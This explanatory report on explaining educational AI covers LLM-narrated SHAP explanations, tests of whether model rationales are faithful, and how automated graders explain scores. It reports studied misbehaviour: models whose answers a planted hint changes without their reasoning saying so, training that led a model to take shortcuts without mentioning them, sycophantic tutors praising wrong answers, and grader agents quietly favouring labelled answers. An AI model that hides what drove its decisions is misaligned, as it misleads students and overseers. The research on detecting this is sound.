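He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, automated both the check and the correction. One language model, the narrator, writes the text. Another, the evaluator, extracts the values, signs and ranks from it, and code compares them with the SHAP table. The narrator then gets a list of errors, such as a wrong sign for absences, and rewrites the text. In some versions, a critic adds the correct answer and explains how to fix the text. The process stops when the evaluator finds no errors or the narrator reaches the limit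 on rewrites.

They tried this on 100 narratives from five datasets, 20 of them about students. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role and no critic, the number of unfaithful narratives fell from 30 to 6 after one rewrite and to 3 after two. Among the student narratives, it fell from 8 to 1. Weaker models usually needed the critic's instructions, and instructions generated by simple rules were about as good as those written by a language model.

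These results probably overstate somewhat how well the method works. He and Martens started with the worst of four sets of narratives to leave room for improvement. The evaluator that guided the rewriting also did the final scoring, so a narrative with an error it couldn't detect would count as a success. The researchers examined the narratives that failed but did not systematically check those that passed. They cite the earlier trial in which no faulty narrative passed, but that trial scrambled whole tables, which produces more obvious errors than a single misplaced "slightly".

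In most of its known mistakes, the evaluator marked a correct narrative as wrong. Words such as "slightly", "minor" and "modest" don't give a clear order of importance, and five language models voting together still disagreed about some of them. The practical solution is to state the rank, as in "the second most important factor", which is duller but unambiguous.

He and Martens also tested an agent whose only job was to make the text flow better. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25 to 28 narratives were still unfaithful after two rewrites, only slightly fewer than the original 30. For example, the agent recommended grouping the favourable factors together, which reads well but puts the factors in the wrong order. A developer who wants text that is both fluent and faithful should improve the flow first and check faithfulness last.

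### Fixed templates

A much older solution is a *template*, a fixed sentence with gaps that code fills from the table: "[Feature] raised your estimated risk most." If the code is correct, every value, sign and rank will match the attributions. A template can't add an invented history of failure or use a more negative tone for boys. It also takes almost no computation, while a checking loop needs several language model calls for each student.

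Templates are stiff, and someone has to write sentences for every kind of feature and every awkward case, including the student whose main features are all favourable. Readers may also like them less. In the iLLuMinaTE study, students gave lower ratings to the ordinary explanations, each a chart with a brief text, which were the closest to templates in any of these experiments.

Narration also raises a privacy concern, because the narrator has to be given the student's data, and the most faithful language models in the fairness study ran on outside companies' servers. A school could run a small model itself, but the small models in that study were the least accurate. Training a small model for one task may help. Pan and colleagues' model has about two billion parameters and runs on a laptop, and 98.8 per cent of its narratives about a national sample of students passed an audit against the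 attributions, with no made-up figures. Their task and audit were different, so that pass rate isn't directly comparable with the other results.

For most dashboards, code should generate the reasons, and a language model should at most write the text around them. Developers who prefer full narratives from the model should check each one and show a template instead if it still fails after the last rewrite.

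Even a template repeats any faults in the attributions used to fill it. "Late work raised your estimated risk most, by 35 points" matches the SHAP value exactly, but the invented student's estimated risk would fall by 50 points if the work were on time. A developer can avoid this by rerunning the model without the late work and filling the template with the result, so that the only match left to check is between the sentence and the model's output.

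## When a language model explains its own answer

A developer can check a narrative about a risk score against the attributions it describes. When a language model makes the decision itself, as in a tutor that marks practice answers, there are usually no attributions to check against. The same model produces both the decision and the *rationale*, the reasons it gives for that decision, and nothing guarantees that the two match.

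### Before the answer, after it, or in summary

A language model generates text piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything before it, including the developer's instructions, the conversation and the model's own text so far. How well a rationale can reflect the decision therefore depends partly on when the model writes it.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice known as *chain of thought*. The answer then depends partly on that reasoning. But the model still has access to the question and the instructions, and something in them can determine the answer regardless of the reasoning. It can also influence the reasoning without being mentioned in it.

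If a student asks "Why is that wrong?" after the tutor has marked an answer, the model writes a justification. This text cannot have contributed to the mark, which came first. It may still be accurate, but the model can usually produce convincing reasons for a mark even if the mark is wrong. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) lists sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), bias and invented content among the causes of coherent but misleading rationales.

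Some developers hide the model's full reasoning and show users a shorter text. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all show what seems to be a summary. A summary can omit the step that mattered to the answer, and it can't restore anything missing from the original reasoning.

In an invented example, a tutor built on a language model sets the exercise 3/4 − 1/4, and its hidden instructions include an answer key that reads "1/2". A student types 0.5. The model marks this wrong because it doesn't match the key, and tells the student, "Questions about fractions need fractions as answers." Some teachers would agree with that rule, but the model would have accepted 0.5 if the key had read "0.5".

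### The hint test

Changing the answer key and rerunning the tutor is a simple *hint test*. In this kind of test, a researcher gives a model a question with and without an added cue, selects the cases where the answer switches to the one the cue suggests, and checks whether the model's rationale mentions the cue.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added cues to models' prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that these changed the models' answers without appearing in their written reasoning. Chen and colleagues used the same method in 2025 to test six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. Hints that changed an answer appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning 25 per cent of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent of the time.

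In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the test to 12 models from nine families, all with publicly available weights. Young used 498 multiple-choice questions, ranging from undergraduate subjects to graduate-level science. For each question, Young chose a wrong option at random and used the same six kinds of hint to point to it. In 41,832 runs, the five kinds of hint that added text changed 10,276 answers to the hinted option. The sixth, which moved that option to the top of the list, changed 186.

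| Hint | Answers changed | Reasoning relied openly on the hint, strict judge (%) | Reasoning acknowledged the hint, looser check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is correct | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Data tags give this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
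| A stolen answer key gives this option | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of cases by the strict measure. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size. The two types of hint that the models acknowledged least often both apply social pressure. This is worrying for tutoring, because a student who writes "My teacher said it's B" applies much the same pressure as the professor hint.

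The two measures differ because the looser one accepts any matching keyword, while the stricter one uses another language model to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A model might write "The professor says C, but let me work it out" and then arrive at C. That response would pass the keyword check but could fail the strict one, which may explain much of the 43-point gap for the professor hint. Young considers the ranking of models stable across the two measures, but Qwen3.5-27B came first on one and seventh on the other.

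The wording of the hints also affects the scores. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent here, nearly twice its score in 2025, and Young thinks more explicit hints are part of the reason. Young ran each version of a question only once, so some answers may have switched by chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* advises against treating single runs as conclusive. Comparing published rates from different studies is therefore a poor way for schools to choose a tutor.

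Students often see only the final reply, which mentioned the hint much less often than the reasoning text did. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6 per cent of the final replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young calls this suppression, which seems too strong. The prompt told the models to select one answer and did not ask for an explanation, so short replies would naturally leave the hint out. Still, a student who read only the reply would usually not learn that the hint had changed it.

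Training can make even the full reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that the share of shortcuts a model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent in a small training run that penalized shortcuts in its written reasoning.

### Whether an omission is unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test wrongly treats incompleteness as unfaithfulness. A model performs a huge number of operations at once, and any readable account must omit most of them. A rationale that omits the hint may therefore be an accurate but partial report. They first reproduced the usual result in three small models. When a hint changed a model's answer, at least 80 per cent of the rationales did not mention the hint. They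 then looked for signs that these rationales were faithful in other ways.

In their most informative experiment, they took reasoning that a model had written after seeing the professor hint, but which never mentioned the professor, and gave it to the model with the original question and no hint. This made the hinted answer more likely for every model and set of questions. The reasoning had therefore carried part of the hint's influence and didn't just justify an answer the model had already settled on. When the hint was a data tag containing the answer, more of its influence generally bypassed the reasoning.

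This is good evidence that written reasoning can contribute to an answer, but it doesn't show that a reader can learn from the reasoning why it went in that direction. In the invented tutor example, the sentence about fractions could be a real step towards the mark, and the student still wouldn't find out about the answer key.

In another experiment, Zaman and Srivastava repeated each question many times and estimated the chance that at least one rationale in a batch would mention the hint. With the professor hint and batches of 16, this chance rose to almost 90 per cent for one model but stayed below 50 per cent for the other two. They take the rise as a sign that the rationales are incomplete. But a model that mentioned the hint at random in only 13 per cent of its rationales would also reach almost 90 per cent in batches of 16. They reply that random mentions can't easily explain why the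 other two hints showed almost no rise. A very low rate of mentions could explain that, though, and a student normally sees only one rationale.

They also replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. If the answer changed, they counted the reasoning as faithful, because the answer had depended on it. In many settings, more than 20 per cent of the rationales that had failed the hint test passed this one. In a further test, which made the model unlearn individual reasoning steps, more than half passed for some models. The language model they used to detect mentions of the hint was unreliable. Only 36 per cent of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31 per cent of the real ones. But the results of these two tests held up when they kept only rationales with no hint-related words.

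Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out a hint doesn't make the rest of a rationale false. But for a student who wants to know what decided a mark, a rationale that omits the deciding factor is no more useful than a false one.

### The prediction test

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* avoids the problem of omissions by measuring how much a rationale helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. It used 7,000 pairs of questions. Most questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, were about people described by a short list of facts. The two questions in a pair usually differed in one or two facts. Five other language models acted as observers. Each saw the first question and the tested model's answer, then predicted that model's answer to the second question, once with the rationale and once without.

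The score is the share of the possible improvement that the rationale delivers:

(accuracy with rationale − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 75 per cent of the time without the rationale and 82 per cent with it, the score is 7 ÷ 25, or 28 per cent. The 18 models in the study scored between 11 and 37 per cent, so every model's rationales contained some information about its behaviour. The researchers also object that the hint test, unlike the prediction test, becomes less informative as models improve and hints stop changing their answers.

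A simpler explanation for these scores is that any sensible rationale would help, whoever wrote it. The researchers checked this by substituting a rationale from a different model that had given the same answer. The scores fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points. For the GPT-5 family, the average was 35.9 per cent with a model's own rationales and 31.7 per cent with another model's. A model's own rationales do seem to contain some information about its decisions that another model's lack, but another model's rationales provide roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

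Between 5 and 15 per cent of rationales, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2's answer was to let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and its rationale was a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, its answer was to swerve. A software tutor could mislead a student in the same way if it gave a rule for marking and didn't apply it to the next exercise.

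### Three verdicts on one rationale

These tests can give conflicting results for the same sentence. Suppose the model in the invented tutor wrote "Questions about fractions need fractions as answers" before it gave the mark.

| Test | A rationale is faithful if | Verdict on the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Hint test | it mentions what changed the answer | Unfaithful, because it omits the answer key |
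| Ellipsis test | the answer changes without it | Faithful if removing the sentence changes the mark |
| Prediction test | it helps people predict related answers | Helpful if the other keys contain fractions, misleading if they contain decimals |

The prediction test is usually best for a student doing practice exercises, because the student wants to know which answers the tutor will accept next time. A teacher looking into a suspicious mark needs the hint test, because the teacher is worried that something irrelevant affected the result. The ellipsis test is mainly useful to researchers, since a student gains little from knowing that the reasoning played some part in the mark.

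### Testing the tests

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) examines whether tests of this kind can tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. The researchers needed models whose reasons were already known, so they edited the facts stored in the models. For example, one version of a model might treat the singer Rihanna as a researcher and another might treat her as a lawyer. Both would answer "no" to "Is Rihanna a singer?", but for different reasons. The explanation "No, she is a researcher" is faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. A good test should give the faithful explanation a higher score, which random scoring would do half the time.

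None of the seven tests beat guessing on all four tasks with both main models. The most reliable test rewords the reasoning and measures whether the answer stays the same. It did significantly better than chance in five of eight comparisons. The ellipsis test's results ranged from 27 to 82 per cent, which weakens its support for the argument about incompleteness, especially because that argument relied on a cruder version that recorded only whether the answer changed.

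A prediction test scored below 8 per cent throughout, but this doesn't show that it rated unfaithful explanations higher. The test gives only a few possible scores, so many pairs probably tied, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. It also measured whether an explanation helps predict the answer to the same question, whereas *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used related questions. Zaman and Srivastava didn't include the hint test, and the edits in their benchmark didn't always work, particularly in a task about capital cities. Even so, a single score from any of these tests doesn't prove that a rationale is faithful.

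### Explaining the subject and explaining the decision

Much of what an AI tutor writes explains the subject rather than the tutor's own decisions. For example, a worked solution might turn 3/4 − 1/4 into 2/4 and then 1/2. If every step is correct and clear, the solution can teach the student well even if the model got the answer from a key and wrote the steps afterwards. A teacher can check whether the mathematics is right without knowing anything about the model.

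Explanations such as "Why I marked this wrong" and "I chose this exercise because you confuse numerators and denominators" are presented as reports of why the model made a decision, unlike explanations that only teach the subject. A correct lesson on fractions doesn't make these reports true. Feedback often mixes the two kinds of explanation, as in "I marked this wrong because you added the denominators". If the student did add the denominators, the sentence is useful even if the model actually relied on the answer key. Faithfulness matters most when the mark is wrong or debatable, since the student then needs to know what to challenge.

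Explanations of the subject can also mislead students. Young's hints all pointed to wrong options, so the models produced thousands of pieces of reasoning that ended in wrong answers. A student who suggests a wrong answer might similarly get a fluent derivation of it. *Discerning minds or generic tutors?* (2025), an evaluation of language models as tutors, includes an example in which a student answered 30 instead of 36 and the tutor replied, "Great, you've found that the divisor is 30." In other cases, a tutor praised a wrong answer and then contradicted the praise.

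Readers are poor judges of whether an explanation shows how a model reached its answer. Palod and colleagues showed high-school graduates difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw DeepSeek-R1's actual reasoning, and others saw a justification written by a different model. Participants rated the other model's justification as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83 per cent of the time, compared with 56.5 per cent for the actual reasoning.

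| What participants saw | Correct answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4 | 54.2 |
| Answer and full reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 |
| Answer and justification | 74.0 | 58.0 |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, participants who saw the model's reasoning accepted about as many wrong answers as those who saw only the answer, and more of the correct ones. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that showing the reasoning increases false trust. Arguments for and against an answer look more promising for a tutor, since they were the only format that clearly lowered acceptance of wrong answers in the sample. But with 25 people in each group, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

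A developer can often explain a decision without a rationale from the model. If the mark depends on whether the student's answer matches the key, ordinary code can compare the two and display "The expected answer was 1/2". If a language model has to judge the answer, the developer can rerun the model several times with the student's answer changed and tell the student only what those runs support, such as "The tutor would have accepted 1/2".

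Another option is to make the rationale checkable, as Pan and colleagues do in the audit of their small model for course benefits. The baseline, contributions and remainder in the text must add up to the stated estimate. This catches contradictions, but a network could produce a text with a correct sum and still have reached the estimate another way.

### What is known about tutors

The hint test used multiple-choice benchmarks, and the prediction test mainly used questions about health, business and ethics. Neither study tested a tutoring product, so applying their results to tutors is an inference. Tutors often run on similar models, so we can reasonably expect the same kinds of failure, but the rates could be quite different in a long conversation with a student. Palod and colleagues' experiment is closer to tutoring because it used exam problems and young adults, but the participants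 were judging answers rather than learning from a tutor. The failures in *Discerning minds or generic tutors?* come from tutoring dialogues, but the researchers recorded them as teaching errors, not as evidence about faithfulness.

Education researchers have only recently begun to study whether language models' rationales are faithful. *From Scoring to Explanations* noted in June 2026 that nobody had systematically compared the faithfulness of these rationales in education with that of established methods such as SHAP. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) uses the short rationales that language models give when labelling classroom talk as clues to which labels are wrong, without assuming that they reflect the models' reasoning. This is a sensible use of rationales, since a hesitant or muddled one can warn of a wrong label even if it isn't faithful.

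A vendor could test its own tutor by giving it the same student answers with and without a remark such as "My teacher said this is right", repeating each version several times, and counting how often the mark changes. The vendor would then read the explanations for the changed marks. If they seldom mention the remark, the tutor shouldn't present them as the reasons for its marks.

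## Explanations of automated grades

A wrong mark on a practice exercise does little harm, but a score on an essay or language test can determine whether a university admits a student. An automated scorer is a model that uses a rubric to score such work or to rate a lesson. The way developers build the scorer mostly determines how much of a score the software can truthfully explain.

### Three designs

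The oldest design measures defined features of a text and combines them with a formula. For example, a scorer might start every essay at 1 point, add 1 point per 100 words up to a maximum of 3, and add another point if the essay has at least five linking words such as "however". An essay of 250 words with six linking words would get 4.5 points. The software can show the student this whole calculation, and the student can work out how any change would affect the score.

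The names of the features can still mislead. Labeling the last point "Organization" would overstate what the scorer measures, because a student could earn that point by scattering five "howevers" through a disorganized essay. The label "linking words: 6" is faithful, and it also lets a teacher see how crude the scorer is.

Real scorers of this kind use many more features. *On the application of Large Language Models for language teaching and assessment* (2023) describes a comparison between a GPT model and 45 features of vocabulary, sentence structure and cohesion. The features alone agreed with human raters better than the GPT model did, but a combination of the two agreed best. GPT models have improved a lot since then, so the ranking may no longer hold. Whichever model a developer uses, though, the combination is harder to explain, because one of the inputs to the formula is that model's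 score, and the formula doesn't show how the model produced it.

The Duolingo English Test is an online exam that universities use to check applicants' English. According to Duolingo's *Scoring Guide for Teachers* (2026), AI scores written answers on content, coherence, grammar and vocabulary. *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) explains that the test splits writing ability into parts and lets a language model's rating affect the score only through the part it belongs to. A model that rates coherence therefore can't change the grammar component, and the developers can measure how much each part contributed. The paper quotes a report on the test's scoring by Madnani and colleagues, which argues that scoring directly with deep learning "cedes both control and verifiability".

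This design can support a statement such as "Grammar lowered your score more than coherence did", but it can't explain why the model rated coherence as it did. The restriction also doesn't guarantee that a model measures only the quality it is labeled with. A model that rates coherence takes the answer's text as input, so bad spelling might lower its rating.

Test takers see less than the design could show them. They get a writing score from 10 to 160, but the guide doesn't mention a separate mark for each criterion. It includes 18 sample answers with commentaries that explain their scores in terms of the criteria. It also warns that the AI analyses many language features as clues to ability, rather than judging writing the way a human rater does. Duolingo reports that the AI agrees with human scores about 85 per cent of the time, roughly as often as two humans agree. This agreement is a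 good reason to trust the scores, but it doesn't show whether the explanations are faithful.

In the newest design, a single language model reads the student's work and the rubric, then writes both a grade and a rationale. Developers like this design because it needs little or no training data and produces fluent feedback, but it offers the weakest guarantee that the rationale reflects how the model arrived at the grade.

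| Design | What the software can truthfully show | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Defined features and a readable formula | Every feature and what it added to the score | Whether the features measure good writing |
| Separate models for separate parts of the score | How much each part contributed | Why a model rated its part as it did |
| One language model for grade and rationale | What the model received, and how the grade changes when the input changes | How the model arrived at the grade |

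### Which sentences decided the score

*From Scoring to Explanations* tested explanations of scores for teaching. It used more than 1,600 transcripts of elementary mathematics lessons, cut into 6,005 15-minute segments. One expert had rated each segment from 1 to 7 for the quality of the teacher's feedback to students. The researchers set aside 1,230 segments for testing.

The researchers compared eight older, smaller language models, which they fine-tuned on the experts' ratings, with nine larger models, which they prompted with the rubric and one example for each score. For the fine-tuned models, they used SHAP to rank the sentences by their contribution to the score. They asked the larger models to name the ten sentences that had most influenced the score. They then removed the top ten sentences one at a time and had the same model rescore the segment after each removal.

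They concluded that SHAP was substantially more faithful than the language models' choices. This conclusion needs care because the fine-tuned scorers had learned very little. Their average error was between 0.96 and 1.00 points, no better than the 0.96 that would result from giving every segment the same middling score. The larger models had higher average errors, from 1.02 to 1.98 points. A teacher would therefore learn little about the quality of the lesson from even a faithful explanation of these scores.

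The removal results are also closer than the conclusion suggests. This table compares the fine-tuned model whose score changed most with the largest language model.

| | BERT large, sentences ranked by SHAP | Qwen3 235B, its own choice of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop per sentence removed | 0.0329 | 0.0388 |
| Average drop per random sentence removed | 0.0082 | −0.0036 |
| Total drop after 1 sentence | 0.080 | 0.031 |
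| Total drop after 9 sentences | 0.315 | 0.247 |
| Total drop after 10 sentences | 0.329 | 0.388 |
| Standard deviation of the model's scores | 0.41 | 1.13 |

The sentences the language model chose affected its score more than the sentences SHAP chose affected any fine-tuned model's score. But the average drop per sentence across all models of each kind was 0.018 points with SHAP's choices and 0.017 with the language models' choices. On these figures alone, the two methods were about equally good.

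Other details favour SHAP. The fine-tuned models gave nearly every segment a score close to 4, so a drop of a third of a point was large for them. Removing ten sentences changed BERT large's scores by 0.8 of their standard deviation, but Qwen3 235B's by only 0.34. By this measure, SHAP's choices for every fine-tuned model beat those of eight of the nine language models, although in one case only narrowly.

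SHAP also ranked sentences in the right order more often. For BERT large, the first sentence on the list had the largest effect, and each later one added less. For Qwen3 235B, the tenth sentence moved the score by 0.141 points, more than four times as much as the first, and the model overtook BERT large only at that last step. A teacher who read only the top of Qwen3's list would have missed the most influential sentence.

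Even so, the experiment can't show whether SHAP would explain a language model's score better than the model's own choices do, because the researchers never computed SHAP values for the language models. In their closest test, they removed the sentences that SHAP had picked for a fine-tuned model and had a language model score what was left. They report that removing the first sentence often caused a large shift in the score. This is their strongest evidence, because SHAP found a sentence that affected the language model's score without having access to that model.

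The prompt was also not a fair test of whether language models can explain their own grades. It attributed the score to an expert, although a model had predicted it, so the language model was guessing what had influenced someone else. A student who asks an AI grader "Why did you give me this grade?" is asking it to explain its own decision, and the answers might be better or worse.

The two kinds of list had little in common, with an average overlap of 0.085 (the number of sentences on both lists divided by the number on either). Two lists of ten with that overlap share one or two sentences, while two random lists of ten from a segment of 100 sentences would share one on average. Both lists could still be right, because they explained different scorers, which may have relied on different sentences.

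Some of the sentences that SHAP picked, such as "635." and "1, 2, 3.", look absurd as reasons. The language models' choices include "You think it's not a polygon because it has a curved side", which sounds like feedback to a student and which most teachers would find more plausible as a reason. But the scorer does no better than a constant guess, so SHAP's odd choices may well be the faithful ones.

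A screen that highlighted ten sentences as "the reasons for this score" would exaggerate their importance. Removing them changed the score by an average of less than 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, even in the most responsive models. Rises and falls partly offset each other in that average, so the scores of some segments may have changed more. The researchers also warn that deleting sentences disrupts the flow of a conversation, which might affect language models more than the fine-tuned ones. A more accurate caption would use the lesson's actual figures in a sentence such as "Without these ten sentences, the model would have given 4.1 instead of 4.4".

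### A mark for each criterion

Many rubrics have several criteria, and a screen that shows "Grammar 3, Vocabulary 5, Cohesion 4" looks like an explanation of the overall grade. The low grammar score implies that the student should work on grammar, which is good advice only if the scorer judged grammar separately.

Huang and colleagues looked for separate judgements inside 25 language models as they scored 75 responses to BESTEP, an English test for college students in Taiwan. The test has three writing tasks (short answers, an email giving an opinion, and an essay) and is scored on six criteria: grammar, vocabulary, cohesion, spelling and punctuation, relevance to the task, and relevance of the argument.

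They began by *probing* the models. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula fitted to predict something from those numbers, in this case the score given by human raters. If it succeeds on responses it wasn't fitted to, the activations contain information about the quality of the writing. For the essays, probes did better than chance in all 25 models, and at the best layer they explained an average of about 77 per cent of the variation in human scores. For the short answers, they clearly beat chance in only nine models.

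Successful probing shows that a model contains certain information, but not that the model uses it. To find out what affects the score, the researchers had to intervene.

The researchers took 26 high-scoring responses and had another language model make each one worse on a single criterion at a time, for example by adding grammatical errors while leaving the vocabulary alone. Two trained raters compared each of the 104 damaged versions with its original and correctly identified the criterion every time. The researchers then used the average difference in activations between the good and the damaged versions as a "direction" for each criterion. The directions for different criteria were partly distinct in the email and essay tasks, but those for grammar and spelling were practically the same in the short answers.

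They then *steered* the models by adding one of these directions to the activations while a model processed a damaged response. Adding the grammar direction should make the model treat the response as if its grammar were better. The researchers reasoned that if the model evaluated the criteria separately, the grammar direction should help a response with bad grammar more than the vocabulary direction would.

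Matching the direction to the response made little difference to the score. Directions for five of the six criteria raised the score by 0.17 to 0.36 points on average when the researchers used them on matching responses, while the direction for relevance of the argument had no detectable effect. But a matching direction raised the score by only 0.0074 points more than a mismatched one, or 1.74 per cent of the effect. This advantage was 1.9 per cent among the seven models whose scores agreed best with human raters. It was larger but still small, at 8.3 per cent, for the quarter of directions that the researchers had measured most reliably.

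Huang and colleagues conclude that the models have one shared control for the score rather than separate controls for the criteria. But they measured only the overall score, so another explanation is possible. If a scorer judged grammar and vocabulary separately and added the two marks, raising either mark by half a point would raise the total by half a point, even if only the grammar was bad. Such a scorer could respond equally to both directions and still have a meaningful grammar mark. The researchers started from strong responses, which should leave less room for the vocabulary mark to rise, but an artificial push inside the network may not be limited by the top of the scale.

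The study has other limits, most of which the researchers point out. All the models were small, with at most about 10 billion parameters, and none had been tuned to follow instructions or to grade. Their scores agreed only modestly with human scores (the median correlation was 0.41). All the responses came from one test. Larger models trained for grading could behave quite differently.

Human raters may also fail to judge the criteria separately. In the *halo effect*, a rater's overall impression of an essay influences the marks for individual criteria, so a well-argued essay gets a generous mark for grammar. A model trained on such marks might reproduce the pattern. The BESTEP responses had only overall human scores, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the models had mixed up the criteria themselves or reproduced a mix-up in human marking.

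The study therefore gives developers good reason to check criterion marks before showing them to students, though it doesn't prove that the marks from today's graders are meaningless. Developers can do this without access to a model's activations. They can take an essay, add only grammatical errors, and have the scorer mark every criterion again. The grammar mark should fall and the others should stay roughly the same. A little spillover is normal, since even the study's spelling errors included missing capital letters, which a rater might count as grammar. But if the vocabulary mark falls as far as the grammar mark, the screen should show only the overall grade.

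The same check would suit a system like Duolingo's. Its structure ensures that a grammar rating can affect only the grammar component, but only a test with damaged essays can show whether the rating responds mainly to grammar.

### Rationales that resemble a human rater's

Some researchers evaluate an automated scorer's rationales by comparing them with those of human raters. Hua, Jiao and Song (2025), in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, did this with 30 emails that American college students had written in Chinese for an exam task. Seven language models graded the emails and gave reasons. The researchers converted each rationale into numbers representing its meaning, then used them to measure the rationale's similarity to that of a certified human rater. Identical texts would score 1, and unrelated ones about 0.

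This procedure measures plausibility because it compares two texts without considering how the model arrived at its grade. A program that picked grades at random and pasted in the human rater's comments would get a perfect similarity score. The rater had also prompted the models in the study with examples that included essays the rater had scored, which helped make their output sound like the rater's.

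Agreement on the grade was only loosely related to similarity of the reasons. GPT-4o's grades agreed best with the human rater's, but its rationales had an average similarity of only 0.45 when the grades matched. OpenAI's o1 had the most similar rationales, at 0.60, although its grades ranked fifth of the seven for agreement.

Hua and colleagues write that a model's rationale was consistently more similar to the human's when both gave the same grade. Their figures show the opposite for six of the seven models, whose rationales were more similar when the grades differed by one point. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, averaged 0.57 for matching grades and 0.62 for grades one point apart. The groups are small (one contains a single essay), so the reversal may be chance. It could also be real, since two raters can both write "clear ideas, frequent grammatical errors" and disagree about whether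 that deserves a 3 or a 4.

Such comparisons are still useful. If a model keeps generating praise for vocabulary where experienced raters discuss the argument, its feedback probably needs work, whether or not it is faithful.

### Influences that a rationale should disclose

A student would want to know if anything besides the essay affected the grade. Researchers have found at least two such influences on language models that grade or compare texts, and both could easily arise in a school.

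One factor is the work that the model graded earlier in the same session. In *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model Grok grade 50 reading reports from a graduate software engineering course in three ways: each in a fresh session, all in one session in alphabetical order of file name, and all in one session in reverse order. They ran each version three times and averaged the grades.

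Grades from the continuing sessions differed significantly from those in fresh sessions, and the students' ranking changed too. The researchers measured agreement between rankings with a coefficient on which 1 is perfect and anything below 0.5 is poor. Agreement was 0.37 between fresh sessions and the alphabetical session, and 0.53 between the two continuing sessions, so a student's rank depended partly on whose reports came first. Ordinary variation explains only some of this, because agreement never fell below 0.67 when Grok repeatedly graded all 180 reports in fresh sessions.

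It is less clear that the continuing sessions made the grades worse. Of the reports that human graders had marked low, fresh sessions placed 42 per cent in the bottom fifth, compared with 33 and 25 per cent for the continuing sessions. Few of the 50 reports were marked low, so these percentages probably represent about five, four and three reports.

The researchers didn't examine whether the feedback mentioned the earlier reports. They prompted the model for a grade, strengths and improvements, so it had no obvious place to mention those reports. A student reading the strengths and weaknesses would reasonably assume that these alone had determined the grade. The researchers recommend a fresh session for each batch of submissions, but earlier reports could still affect later ones within a batch, so a fresh session for every student is safer.

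The other influence is a label attached to the work. In *Value Leakage*, a study of how language models' own preferences affect their answers, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked two AI agents to pick the best of four answers to each question in a file. One model had written all the answers, but a column in the file attributed them at random to four different models, so an unbiased grader would have picked each label 25 per cent of the time. Both agents favoured answers attributed to a more capable model. On a set of mathematical proofs, Claude Code picked answers labelled "Claude Opus 3" 37 per cent of the time and those labelled "GPT-4o" 26 per cent.

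The researchers checked the agents' messages to the user in 250 runs per agent on each of two sets of questions. None mentioned a possible bias or the use of labels, much as models in hint tests often don't mention the hint. The agents' main task was to produce a file of choices, so one wouldn't expect long explanations, and the researchers didn't look at the agents' private reasoning. The answers also weren't student work. But a gradebook often includes the student's name, class or previous grade, and it would be rash to assume that a grader ignores them.

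Telling the grader to be fair doesn't reliably remove bias. When Betley and colleagues instructed the agents to load only the columns appropriate for a fair assessment, the bias disappeared in Claude Code but not in Codex. When they told the agents to load only the questions and answers, it disappeared in both. A school can also delete the other columns before giving the grader the file.

Labels may change the reasons a model gives as well as its choice. In *Faithful or Fabricated*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small language models compare pairs of summaries, mostly two paraphrases by the same model, and switched the labels that showed where each summary came from. The models' explanations changed even when their verdicts did not. How much this matters is uncertain, because any change to a prompt can alter the wording of a reply. Even in the most affected model, fewer than half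 of the explanations leaned towards the label.

Their proposed remedy is more useful. The model first writes notes on each criterion, with quotations from the text, and can't edit them afterwards. It then scores each criterion from the notes alone. The researchers showed the models false labels, then revealed the true ones and checked whether the verdict changed. Models that gave a direct verdict changed it 76 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to 22 per cent for those that used locked notes.

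A developer could adapt this for essays and enforce it more strictly. The study relied on instructing the model to use only the notes. If the software instead sends the notes to a second model that never receives the essay, the name or the label, the grade can depend only on the notes and the rubric. The notes then list all the evidence behind the grade, but they don't explain why the first model chose those passages. If the first model received the label, it could still have influenced that choice.

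Software can also show what could have influenced a grade without relying on a rationale, because ordinary code assembles everything the model receives. For example, it can print under the grade, "The model graded your essay in a new session, using the rubric and three sample essays. It did not receive your name or your earlier grades." Unlike a rationale, this statement can be checked against the software's records, which would help a student who wants to appeal.

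## Screens for teachers

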